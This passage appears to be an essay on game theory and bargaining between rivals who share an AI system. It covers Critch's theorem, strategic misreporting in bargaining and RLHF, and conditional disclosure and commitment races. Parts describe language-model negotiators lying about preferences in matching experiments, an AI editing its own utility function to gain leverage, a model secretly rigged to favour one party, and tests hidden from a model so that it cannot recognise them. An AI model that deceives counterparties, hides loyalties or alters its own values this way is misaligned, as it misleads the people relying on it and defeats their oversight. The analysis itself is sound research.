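The experiment shows that an agent can follow the rule, but little about how the rule would work between real rivals. In the reviews that the conference published with the paper (NIPS, 2018), one referee complained that the test had very few states and that the agent could observe all of them, unlike the machine in the theory. Two referees doubted that parties could state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work, and one of them added that the parties might not want to.

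### Agreement for contradictory reasons

A and B both prefer the bet, but they cannot both be right about the tint. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argued that an outside observer should give no weight to this kind of agreement. He imagined a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. One group dislikes the country's traditional way of life and wants the bridge because they expect the neighbour's products and people to destroy it. The other group loves that way of life and wants the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone is in favour, and an international organisation is willing to pay.

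Mongin called this spurious unanimity, meaning that people share a preference but have opposite reasons for it. He argued that an observer who defers to the citizens should consider their reasons as well as their preferences, and here the reasons conflict. The organisation therefore cannot justify building the bridge by pointing out that everybody wants it, though the conflict is not an argument against building it. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives an example closer to rival powers, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

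*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel. Each gentleman values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and each believes his chance of winning is at least 85 per cent. Fighting is then worth at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 to each, so both prefer to fight. The paper proposes that society defer to unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities. It proves that, under this condition, society must add up utilities as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its beliefs must be a weighted sum of the individuals' beliefs, with weights that add up to 1.

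A robot built on this principle would combine the parties' beliefs before it acted. With equal weights, A's 90 per cent and B's 10 per cent average to a 50 per cent chance of red. On that estimate the bet is worth 15 to each party, so the robot would split the cake. Critch's robot never combines the parties' beliefs, so it makes the bet.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers a less restrictive test. A deal passes if both parties prefer it to the alternative and would still both prefer it under some single shared belief. A computer scientist might be 90 per cent sure that her start-up will succeed while her investor puts the chance at 30 per cent, but the investment passes because either belief would justify it for both. The cake bet fails when the alternative is an even split, because A would prefer the bet only if the chance of red were above 2/3,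 and B only if it were below 1/3.

These objections are less damaging to a shared AI than they first appear, because they concern what an observer should conclude from other people's agreement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say they are not arguing against the duel. Two states that want to bet do not need an economist's approval. But a government that bets on behalf of its citizens, or a mediator who draws up the terms, is in much the same position as Mongin's international organisation.

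Critch does not defend the bet as fair either. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, he said that he did not regard his theorem as a recommendation and expected many bad outcomes from the behaviour it describes. The harm he thought least unlikely was that somebody would simply run the formula, and that people would agree to a deal that looked excellent by their own beliefs, then suffer badly because those beliefs were wrong. He described a trade-off between fairness and cooperation. A deal that lets the parties bet looks better to each of them in advance, so they are more likely to prefer it to their fallbacks.

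Suppose that A and B can fight over the cake, that each is 80 per cent sure of winning and that each would lose 2 points by fighting. Each then expects 0.8 × 30 − 2 = 22 from a fight, so neither will accept an even split worth 20. Both would accept the bet on the tint, which they value at 27. An onlooker who thinks that the two are evenly matched and that either colour is equally likely would value the bet at 15 for each party and the fight at 13. Both parties would still prefer the bet if they shared the onlooker's beliefs, so it passes the 2013 test when the alternative is a fight. Overconfident rivals may therefore have to choose between betting inside a shared machine and betting on a race, and the shared machine would waste less. If they would accept an even split, though, the case for letting them bet is much weaker.

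### The loser's regret

Once the red picture appears, B can expect nothing from the deal and would be better off with even a poor fallback. B made a good bet by its own beliefs and was unlucky, but that gives it no reason to accept the result if it can avoid it. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a party whose prospects have collapsed may be tempted to end the cooperation. Its ability to do so would depend on the rules for amending the machine and the resources it had kept.

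In the interview, Filan suggested that people already live with institutions of this kind. Traders with different beliefs bet against each other on the stock market every day, and the market is stable. Critch replied that there had been revolts against it, such as Occupy Wall Street, and that it concentrates resources among those who predict it best. Filan pointed out that an investor who knows little about individual companies can buy an index fund. Similarly, a party to a shared AI could protect itself by asking the AI to treat it as if it held the other party's beliefs. The weights would then never shift, and in the cake example B would be sure of half the cake. But B would have to give up a bet it considers very favourable, and the parties with the worst judgement may be the least likely to do that.

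Another option is to limit the stakes. Suppose that one tint decides how the robot will divide a long series of cakes, and that the parties value each cake separately. The robot could give the winner all of every second cake and split the others evenly, instead of giving the winner everything. The winner would average 25 points per cake and the loser 10. With the fallbacks of 10 and 5 from the previous section, neither party would gain by leaving. Before the robot sees the tint, each party expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 points per cake, so they keep half of the 7 points that the full bet would have added to an even split.

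A limit like this is not Pareto optimal by the parties' own beliefs when they sign, but they might well choose it anyway. One of the NIPS referees doubted that human parties would insist on Pareto optimality, since people often seem to prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The parties also have a selfish reason to accept the limit, because a bet that the loser can escape is worth less than 27 to the winner.

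### Telling an agreed shift from cheating

If the robot gives A the whole cake, B may wonder whether it is following the agreement or A has tampered with it. B will find the innocent explanation harder to accept if B thought red was unlikely. Suppose that B cannot see the camera's pictures, and that before the cake arrived B thought there was a 5 per cent chance that A had rigged the robot to favour her whatever the camera showed. B also thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that the camera would show red. For B, the probability that the robot was untampered and the camera showed red was 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and the probability that A had rigged the robot was 0.05. After losing the cake, B should think it about 34 per cent likely that A cheated (0.05 / 0.145). If B had considered the two colours equally likely, the figure would be below 10 per cent.

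Parties bet most heavily when they are most confident, so the largest shifts they agree to are also the ones that look most like fraud to the loser. This problem would be worse in a system that runs for a long time. If B's beliefs are slightly wrong, B will see the system start out balanced and then drift steadily towards A, and a hidden loyalty to A could produce the same pattern.

B could settle the matter if the machine had explicit weights and kept a record of its observations that both parties trusted. The parties would write down their predictions in advance. B could then multiply the starting weights by the probabilities each side had given to the recorded observations, and check the result. This would not work for a trained model whose priorities nobody can read. B could instead give a copy of the model an invented history in which it saw green, as B had predicted, and check whether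 it switched to favouring B, as an honest model would and a rigged one would not. The test would be useful only if the model could not recognise it as a test.

Even a machine that follows the formula perfectly gives the parties a new reason to interfere with it. If priority depends on what the camera shows, A can gain by putting a red filter over the lens. Two states whose shared AI relied on economic statistics or satellite images would have the same problem, since either could try to make its own forecasts come true or control the data used to check them. The parties would therefore do better to bet only on events that both can observe and neither can influence.

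### When one party knows more

Critch's parties disagree even though neither has anything left to learn from the other. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities and their current beliefs are common knowledge, those beliefs must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. Critch's parties must therefore have started from different probabilities. Critch told Filan that people do, because of their genes and culture.

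He was much more doubtful that the parties would have common knowledge of their disagreement. Two people might argue about whether a loss of privacy to AI systems would leave others distressed, and believe they have found exactly where they differ, when in fact they mean different things by "distressed". In his experience, if people talk for long enough, apparently persistent disagreements always turn out to involve some confusion, misunderstanding or difference in information. If so, a machine that treats the parties' stated beliefs as final will often settle bets that the parties would have called off had they talked for longer.

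The parties' stated beliefs can mislead a machine even when they match. Mongin illustrates this with an urn of many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose that 10 per cent are white. A and B each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. A machine then asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person also drew a white one. If both answer 10 per cent, any average of their beliefs is also 10 per cent, and there is no disagreement for Critch's rule to act on. But the two answers together prove that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. If A and B had heard each other's answers, they would have worked this out and changed their own.

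Deferring to the parties only where they agree about probabilities does not solve this problem. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the rule Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose can require society to go against what everyone would want if they pooled their private information. A planner who knew enough about the parties' beliefs to apply the rule would also know enough to pool the information for them.

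In the cake example, suppose that A is confident because she has secretly tested the camera and found that it nearly always shows red, while B is only guessing. If B knew this, B would also put the chance of red at 90 per cent. The bet would then be worth only 0.1 × 30 = 3 to B, who would insist on sharing. A gains from B's ignorance, and the machine would carry out a deal that B would have refused if B had known about the test. This gives B a reason to be suspicious of any bet that A is eager to make.

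Critch lists information exchange as an open problem for his approach. He suggests that a party might accept a lower priority weight in return for the other side's evidence, but no procedure yet exists for such a trade. One idea is for each party to state what it would believe given each possible belief of the other, and then to look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both statements. There may be several such pairs, though, and no obvious way to choose among them. A party may also not realize that it needs the other's evidence. In the camera example, A's test result would save B from a very bad bet, but B thinks the bet is worth 27 until it sees the result, so it has no reason to give anything up for it.

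In the interview, Critch said he would like institutions to share information before they settle how an AI will treat them. A machine should generally leave people's preferences as they are, but people can improve their beliefs by comparing evidence, and his theorem leaves this out. Rival states would therefore exchange evidence before negotiating over weights, and bet only on whatever disagreement remains. They could probably do this with scientific data about the climate or the economy. It would be much harder with intelligence reports or weapons test results, because sharing them may reveal how a state obtained them or what it can do.

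## Why parties misstate their interests and alternatives

Every bargaining rule needs figures for the parties' utilities and fallbacks, and often only the party itself can supply them. A party that knows the rule can usually do better by giving false figures.

In the cake example, A expects 10 without a deal and B expects 5, and the equal-gains rule gives B 16.7. If B claims a fallback of 10, the two sides look identical, so the robot splits the cake and B gets 20. Each further point that B claims, up to 25, gets it another third of a point. At a claim of 25, B gets 25 and A gets 10, the same as she expects without a deal.

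A can exaggerate too. If both claim a fallback of 21, no deal seems possible, because the most B can get while A has 21 is 18. They then get only their real fallbacks, 10 for A and 5 for B, although an even split would have given them 20 each.

B can also lie about its interests. Suppose it reports its fallback truthfully but says that half a cake is worth only 15 to it. The even split now appears to give each party a gain of 10, so the equal-gains rule selects it, and B's true utility is 20. Nash's rule is harder to manipulate in this example, since B gains nothing by claiming a fallback of 15 or less. But claiming a fallback of 20 would still raise B's utility from 20 to 22.5.

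If B knew A's fallback, it could lie without losing the deal. Suppose instead that A is honest, and B thinks A's fallback is probably 10 but might be 16. If B claims that its own fallback is 22, they will reach a deal in both cases, worth 24 or 22 to B. If B claims 25, it gets 25 when A's fallback is 10, but when A's fallback is 16 there is no deal and B gets only its real fallback of 5. Claiming 25 is better for B on average if B thinks there is less than a 1 in 18 chance that A's fallback is 16. A rational party will therefore sometimes lose a deal that both sides wanted.

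### What no procedure can achieve

The parties could try a different procedure, such as sealed offers, several rounds of haggling or a neutral chair. Economists can analyse all of these at once with the revelation principle, which Roger Myerson set out in 1979. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. For any equilibrium of any procedure, there is another procedure in which the parties report their private information to a coordinator, and honest reporting is an equilibrium that produces the same outcomes.

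*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains why any result that parties can reach in equilibrium by bluffing can also be reached by a procedure in which they report honestly. A coordinator asks each party for the truth, works out what that party would have done in the original game, and does it on the party's behalf. Since the coordinator already does the bluffing, nobody has a reason to lie to it. This is called the revelation principle, and it implies that if no honest procedure can achieve some result, no other procedure can achieve it in equilibrium either, though real negotiators may still lie.

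The two economists used this to prove a limit on what bargaining can achieve. Suppose A has started to build a system and B wants to buy a fixed share of it, such as half of the system's working time. A knows how much it would lose by giving up the share, and B knows how much it would gain. The theorem has the following conditions.

- The share is indivisible, B pays for it in money, and both parties are risk neutral.
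- A's cost and B's value are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other.
- Each figure could lie anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap, so a sale might or might not be worthwhile.
- Each party knows its own figure before it decides whether to take part, and will refuse if it expects to lose.
- No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no procedure produces a sale in exactly those cases where B's value is higher than A's cost.

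It is expensive to get both sides to report truthfully. B will report its value truthfully if it always pays A's cost, because its report then decides only whether the sale happens. For the same reason, A will report truthfully if always paid B's value. But in every worthwhile sale B's value is higher than A's cost, so A would receive more than B pays, and somebody else would have to cover the difference. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* describes this as having to give each side the entire gain from the sale.

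In the standard example, A's cost and B's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, say in billions of dollars. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be 1/6, counting occasions without a sale as zero. An outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average to make all those sales possible. Without a subsidy, the best procedure leads to a sale only when B's value exceeds A's cost by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, about 84 per cent of 1/6. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, those with the smallest gains, don't take place.

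A simple procedure reaches this limit. Both parties name a price simultaneously, and if B's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, A asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 1/4, and B offers two-thirds of its value plus 1/12. If the share would cost A 0.3 and is worth 0.7 to B, A asks for 0.45, B offers 0.55, and they trade at 0.5. If the figures are 0.4 and 0.6, A asks for 0.52 and B offers 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a sale would have created 200 million dollars of value.

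The 84 per cent is an illustration, not a forecast, because a shared AI fits the theorem's conditions only loosely. A's cost and B's value both depend on how capable the system will be, so they are probably not independent. B could also buy a larger or smaller share, and according to the textbook chapter, the theorem can fail when quantities are continuous. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an exception to their original result, in which the seller values the item at either 1 or 4 and the buyer values it at either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale, so rivals who know the other side is one of a few types may need only a well-chosen price.

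The losses are worst with one buyer and one seller, which is the position of two great powers, and they shrink as the numbers of each grow. McKelvey and Page (2000) found in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* that under certain assumptions, including uniformly distributed private gains and losses, even the most efficient procedure is biased towards the status quo. For A and B, the status quo is that A keeps her system. Rivals would also bargain over many things at once, and Figueroa (2026) observes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that economists have done little work on negotiations that combine several issues, payments and private information.

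### Private information and war

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight wars when a settlement would spare both sides the losses. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists among his explanations that states cannot credibly commit to a peaceful alternative and that they have incentives to misrepresent private information, such as their military strength.

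DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example from Slantchev and Tarar in which one country, A, offers another, B, a division of disputed territory. As an illustration, suppose the territory is worth 1, a war costs each side 0.1, and B would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong B will accept no less than 0.6, and a weak B no less than 0.2. A thinks the two are equally likely. If A offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If A offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when B is weak and gets a war worth 0.2 to it when B is strong, an average of 0.5. A therefore makes the low offer, and a strong B fights. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement.

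In the example, B does worse by admitting A's inspectors, because they would also discover a weak point that A could then attack. An AI developer that wanted to prove how well it would do in a race might face the same choice. The most convincing evidence would be its model and training methods, which are also what a rival would most like to copy.

### Lying to a machine that learns from feedback

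Parties that have agreed on the terms of a shared AI can still misreport their interests while they train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's responses, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. If parties A and B both supply people to do this, each side can slant its comparisons to shift the model in its favour.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses misreporting mathematically. The paper assumes that each labeller (a person who compares responses) scores a response by adding up its features, each multiplied by a personal weight that may be negative. The training method estimates everyone's weights from their comparisons and looks for the policy with the highest average utility. A method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can do better by misreporting,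 whatever the others do.

One of the paper's examples can be adapted to the household robot. The first plan for the evening gives A and B a utility of 0.5 each. The second gives A 0.75 and B nothing. With honest feedback, the totals are 1 and 0.75, so the robot follows the first plan. But A can answer as though she disliked B's gardening as much as she likes her own cooking. Her apparent utility from the first plan then drops to zero, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, and the robot switches to the second plan. A gains 0.25 and B loses 0.5. Misreporting also works against a method designed to help whoever is worst off, because A can make herself look like that person.

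Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one dishonest labeller can, in the worst case, destroy almost all the value the model could have produced, even with unlimited data. They also prove that any strategyproof method with k labellers will, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies a classic theorem that strategyproof voting rules either always follow one fixed voter or only choose between two fixed options. For two parties the limit would be a half, but one step of the proof assumes at least four labellers.

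One method takes the median of the labellers' estimated weights for each feature, after allowing for errors in the estimates. An extreme report moves a median no further than a moderate one on the same side, so labellers gain little by exaggerating. Their incentive to lie shrinks as each labeller makes more comparisons, and the resulting policy approaches the best one as both the number of labellers and the number of comparisons per labeller grow. The guarantee requires a model that can adjust each feature independently of the others.

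Using the median would not help two rivals much, because the median of two numbers is normally their average, which either party can shift by exaggerating. Hiring more labellers doesn't solve the problem if they take instructions from the two governments, because there are still only two parties. If one government supplied 501 of 1,001 labellers, it could set every median by itself.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a model should combine people's preferences, leaving aside the problem of estimating them. Two kinds of rule are strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misstating their preferences. One holds a vote on each question the model will face, counting which answer people prefer but not how strongly. The other, called random dictatorship, picks a person at random and does what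 that person wants. Developers would not need to run the lottery each time, since they can train a single model whose random variation has nearly the same average effect.

In the cake example, a random dictator would take the whole cake. With equal chances, each party could expect 15 instead of the 20 it would get from sharing, so they would lose a quarter of the value in exchange for honesty. Random dictatorship does badly, according to Wojtowicz and colleagues, when the best policy is a compromise unlike anyone's first choice, as it is here. They prove that the loss has no upper limit. They then applied the rules to people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, including chatbot choices from 2,387 people. The strategyproof rule lost only a limited part of the possible welfare, because people rarely combined the strong and weak preferences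 that cause the worst losses. Rival states choosing how an AI should treat each of them might well have such preferences.

Random dictatorship also needs a probability for each party, and it is strategyproof only if those probabilities do not depend on what the parties report. In the cake example, A will accept any chance of at least 1/3 and B any chance of at least 1/6. The split they agree on within those limits depends on their fallbacks, so each party again has a reason to exaggerate its own fallback.

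The same paper considers a rule that guarantees everyone a minimum level of welfare and otherwise maximises the total. The rule gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Rivals would want this protection because a party's fallback is such a minimum, but the rule would reward a party for pretending to be close to it.

Researchers disagree about how vulnerable ordinary RLHF is to strategic misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that when a developer pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, the model answers each question as a randomly chosen labeller would. Labellers then cannot gain by misreporting, provided they answer consistently and the training questions resemble those the model will face later. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews earlier work that found pooled feedback can act like a Borda count,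 a voting rule that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it. Under that rule, people can gain by ranking their favourite's main competitor lower than they honestly rate it. Two rivals would be unwise to rely on the first result unless they could check that its conditions hold.

Payments are another possibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that pay people so that truthful feedback is in their interest, including some that work when nobody can observe the right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A rival state might need a very large payment to make up for having a smaller say in a powerful AI.

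### Whether AI negotiators would lie

If governments or companies bargain through AI delegates, the delegates' habits will matter. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight language models in a game where an adviser knows a number and wants the listener to act on a somewhat higher one. In theory, the adviser should give vague advice that reveals only a range. In 39,569 calls, the models by default reported the true number plus the increase they wanted, so a listener who knew the size of that increase could subtract it and recover the truth. Models trained to reason step by step could work out the vague strategy when told how many ranges to use, but using it usually left them worse off. The paper therefore warns that the results don't show what these models would do in a setting where being vague would benefit them.

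Other agents have lied when it helped them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language models ranked potential partners under several matching rules. Under one rule that rewards strategic rankings, agents that knew everyone's preferences often misreported their own and got better partners at other agents' expense. Under a more complicated rule, they often misreported their preferences and did worse. A delegate that lies badly may endanger a deal more than one that lies well, since it can cause a breakdown without gaining anything for its own side. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a related 2017 experiment in which an agent trained to maximise its score in negotiations failed to reach agreement with people more often than one trained to imitate humans.

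### Changing one's preferences instead of lying about them

A party that cannot lie successfully might instead change what it wants. B gained by claiming that half a cake was worth only 15 to it. If B is an AI that can edit its own utility function, it could make the claim true, and an inspector who read its code would confirm it. The equal-gains rule would then split the cake, an outcome that the original B valued at 20. No AI is on record as doing this, but governments can do something similar by giving a negotiator with extreme views full authority over the talks.

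Better inspection will not prevent this, because B is no longer hiding anything. If there were reliable records, the parties could agree to use the preferences each had on some earlier date, but a party that saw the negotiations coming could change its preferences before then. A strategyproof rule would be more effective, because B could not get an outcome it truly prefers by reporting false preferences instead of its real ones. If B adopts new preferences and reports them sincerely, the outcome is the same as if it had lied, so B has no reason, judging by its original preferences, to make the change.

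### Disclosing a secret on conditions

B refused to admit inspectors in the war example because A could exploit what they found. B might agree if A were first bound not to do so. DiGiovanni and Clifton model this as a game in which each party submits a program to act for it. Each program can read the other before choosing whether to disclose its owner's secrets and what to do next. In the simplest version, if each program finds that the other is the agreed one, both disclose everything and then carry out the agreed deal. Otherwise, the agreed program discloses nothing and punishes the other party.

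In the war example, B's program would reveal the army's strength and its weak point only to a program that was certain to offer a suitable division and not exploit the weak point. A would then know that B is strong and offer at least 0.6, and there would be no war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem*, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each party at least what it could expect if the others withheld their private information and punished it. This includes every efficient outcome that meets this condition, even where Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would rule efficiency out. The two results are consistent because disclosure here is verifiable, so B can refuse to reveal its fallback but cannot present a false one.

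The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The parties must start with the same beliefs about what private information each might have, and Critch's parties would not. They must also be able to prove their private information, make commitments that depend on each other's programs, and condition their actions on a shared source of random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present-day institution or AI system is transparent enough to meet these conditions, and offer the theorem as an ideal standard.

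Another version doesn't require identical programs. Each program simulates the other and cooperates if the other would cooperate with it. To stop the simulations from going on for ever, each program occasionally cooperates without checking, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. If it does so 1 per cent of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

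A harder problem for a trained model is showing that the program on display is the one that controls its behaviour. Letting the other side read that program might also reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AIs could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would inspect each other and report only their decisions. If a copy tried to send out anything the other side had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

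Even if all of this worked, the parties would still have to choose among the many deals that the folk theorem allows. Honest parties could fail to agree if they had committed to incompatible demands.

### Secure computation and AI mediators

Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result from their inputs without showing those inputs to one another. A and B could use it to apply the equal-gains rule to their fallbacks without having to trust a human go-between. These methods may also help with checks on training, but in a negotiation they hide false inputs as well as true ones. If both parties enter 21, the correct output will be that there is no deal.

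The result can also reveal the other party's fallback. Suppose B enters its true fallback of 5 and learns that the agreed outcome is (21.7, 16.7). B's gain is 11.7, and the rule gives A the same gain, so B can subtract 11.7 from A's 21.7 and find that A entered 10. To prevent this, the parties would have to accept the outcome without seeing the numbers behind it, which would make the deal harder to check.

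An AI mediator could handle positions that don't fit a formula. In one version, each side encrypts its real position and sends it to a language model on secured hardware, which can prove what software it is running and hide the data from its operator. The model searches for terms that both sides could accept and reports any it finds, or reports that it found none. The hardware then erases everything else. Parties could explore a deal without showing weakness, and the model might suggest options they had missed, such as alternating between two divisions of the cake. The idea has not been worked out in detail, and the parties would have to be confident that the model did not favour one side.

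Secrecy alone would not make the parties honest with the mediator. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem covers any procedure, including one run by a third party that sees every report, unless that party subsidises the deal. A mediator that charged for its services could prevent even more worthwhile deals. In the standard example, a profit-maximising broker arranges a sale only when B's value exceeds A's cost by at least 1/2, which reduces the average gain to half of what is possible. A government or charity that feared an AI race might pay the subsidy.

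A mediator could do more if it examined evidence as well as collecting claims. In the war example, it could inspect B's army and tell A only whether the army was strong, keeping the weak point secret. It could also test each developer's model on secured hardware and publish only the scores. Economists have found that when parties can prove such facts safely, they often all do so, because others assume the worst about anyone who refuses. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that this can fail when disclosure itself hurts the party disclosing, or when others are unsure whether a party is able to prove anything. A mediator would also find it hard to verify a developer's complete fallback this way, because the fallback depends on how a race would turn out, and a test score is only part of the evidence about that.

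## Threats, commitments and racing before the deal

Before bargaining begins, a party can improve its position by binding itself to reject low offers, or by pressing ahead with its own AI so that it has less to lose if the talks fail. Either step may help if only one party takes it. But if both bind themselves to reject low offers, they may rule out every deal, and if both press ahead with their own AI, they may end up negotiating during a dangerous race.

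### Before the demands meet

DiGiovanni divides a dispute between two AIs into the phases before and after a moment he calls T. Each AI eventually commits to a program, a complete procedure for making demands and responding to the other side. T is the first moment when each AI knows exactly which program the other has committed to.

A program's actions can depend on the other side's program. In an example adapted from DiGiovanni, A's program might demand the whole cake if A can prove that B would give in to a firm demand. Otherwise, it might demand at least half and fight if B refuses.

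Before T, each AI can commit to some restriction on its program, make the restriction verifiable and tell the other side, though the news may take time to arrive. It can choose its program in stages. For example, it could bind itself never to accept less than half, or hand its remaining choices to a successor that follows a particular theory of rational choice, and leave the details until it knows more.

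An AI can also open or close a channel, such as a server that both sides trust, through which it would learn of the other's commitments. It may have a reason to stay ignorant of them. Suppose B wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will. In the meantime, A could lock in a high demand, and would if A expected B to see the demand and back down. By closing the channel, B shows A that an early demand would have no effect. This is risky, as DiGiovanni notes, because A may try the same thing.

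Anything else counts as preparation, such as thinking through more strategies or building better tools for making commitments. DiGiovanni mentions methods for reading a model's internal workings, which could let one AI confirm what another has committed to do.

After T, the two sides report their demands and what they will do if the talks fail, such as walking away or starting a fight. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If they lock in incompatible demands, each side does what it said it would. By this stage the programs determine how each side will respond, so the sides have already made most of their strategic choices.

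Besides assuming full credibility and no private information, DiGiovanni assumes that only two agents interact at a time. This leaves out reputation, which might lead a state to refuse a reasonable offer from one rival to impress another. His model is less restrictive in other respects. The agents can commit at different times and in several stages, their abilities can change, and neither has to be able to force the other to verify anything. They may also be wrong about each other, so DiGiovanni doesn't assume that they reach an equilibrium.

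### Two demands of 25

The cake example shows why that last assumption matters. Suppose each party can either lock in a demand of 25 or stay flexible and take whatever the other leaves. Suppose also that two flexible parties split the cake evenly. If one party gets 25, at most 10 remains for the other, so if both lock in 25, they reach no deal and each gets its fallback.

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 25 |
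|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A gets 20, B gets 20 | A gets 10, B gets 25 |
| A locks in 25 | A gets 25, B gets 10 | A gets 10, B gets 5 |

A risks nothing by locking in, because her fallback is worth 10, the same as she would get by giving way to B. B does take a risk, because it would get 10 by giving way to A but only 5 if both lock in. If B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A will lock in, it can expect 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17 from locking in and 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 from staying flexible, so it locks in. If A has also locked in, A gets 10 and B gets 5, although each would have got 20 if both had stayed flexible.

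B would have stayed flexible if it had foreseen A's choice. DiGiovanni's model allows this outcome because it does not assume that each side correctly predicts the other.

Better verification helps only if it is fast enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before finding out that it cannot be met.

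A could add an escape clause to accept an even split if B has also locked in a demand for 25. This prevents the breakdown but weakens A's position. B's best reply to an unconditional demand is to take 10, but if B knows about the clause, B can lock in 25 and get 20.

### Making a breakdown cheaper

In 2022 the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to reduce the damage without weakening either side's demands. They considered people who send representatives to play a game for them and can't predict how the representatives will play. These people can jointly change the representatives' instructions so that each person does at least as well as they would have under the old instructions, no matter how the representatives would have played. Oesterheld and Conitzer called such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*.

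Suppose A and B fight over the cake when their demands clash. A would win with probability 7/12, and fighting would take 7.5 points from each of them. A then expects 30 × 7/12 − 7.5 = 10 and B expects 30 × 5/12 − 7.5 = 5, which are their usual fallbacks. They could agree instead to settle any clash by a random draw with the same odds. A clash would then be worth an expected 17.5 to A and 12.5 to B. Each would be 7.5 points better off if their demands clashed, and nothing would change if the demands were compatible.

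The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this "simulated conflict" and compares it with single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies. The cake example obscures how hard this is in practice, because the parties must agree on the odds or trust a simulation to work them out, and rivals who are both confident of winning may do neither.

The Center's other main example is a *surrogate goal*, which is meant to make threats harmless. Suppose A threatens to trample B's garden unless B accepts a smaller share of the robot's time. B could negotiate through a successor that cares slightly more about a particular flowerpot than about the garden. A would then do best to threaten the flowerpot instead. The successor concedes as much as B would have, so A loses no bargaining power. If the talks fail and A carries out her threat, B loses only the flowerpot.

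The parties can use either method without agreeing on what is fair, which is a large advantage over choosing one of the bargaining rules. Both methods reduce the risk of a fight, but a party that was going to get a poor share still gets one.

### Whether the parties would still make the same demands

The obvious objection is that people take more risks when they are insured. Suppose that A and B learn about the draw before they choose their demands. B now gets 25 by locking in 25 if A is flexible, and 12.5 if she isn't. It would get 20 or 10 by staying flexible. Locking in is better in both cases, and the same is true for A. So both lock in, and A gets 17.5 and B gets 12.5. If they would otherwise have split the cake, the draw has made both worse off.

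The improvement is safe only if the parties choose their demands as though a breakdown would still be very harmful. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have identified two ways to state this condition. Under *participation independence*, a party demands what it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known about the refusal before choosing. If B demands 25 whether or not A accepts the draw, but would have demanded only 20 had it known in advance that A would refuse, it meets the first condition but not the second. Which condition a rival would insist on is an open question.

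The order of events may also matter. If B creates a successor that cares about the flowerpot and then lets it choose the demands, the successor still has something to lose. If B fixes the demands first, B can make reckless demands, knowing that only the flowerpot is at risk. A would then have good reason to refuse to deal with the successor.

Parties might not adopt such an arrangement even if all of them would gain from it. A may worry that agreeing to take part will lead B to bargain harder, whether or not B also takes part. The two may also insist on different improvements. If A wants a draw and B wants a fixed payment, they would have to bargain over which to use, and that bargaining could lead to the same losses they were trying to avoid.

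In a 2024 paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues described conditions under which each party would choose a compatible arrangement for its own benefit. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the arrangement leaves no party worse off than if it had conceded everything to the other side. This would help two nuclear powers, for whom a war could be worse than surrender. It doesn't help A and B, whose fallbacks of 10 and 5 are already better than letting the other take the whole cake.

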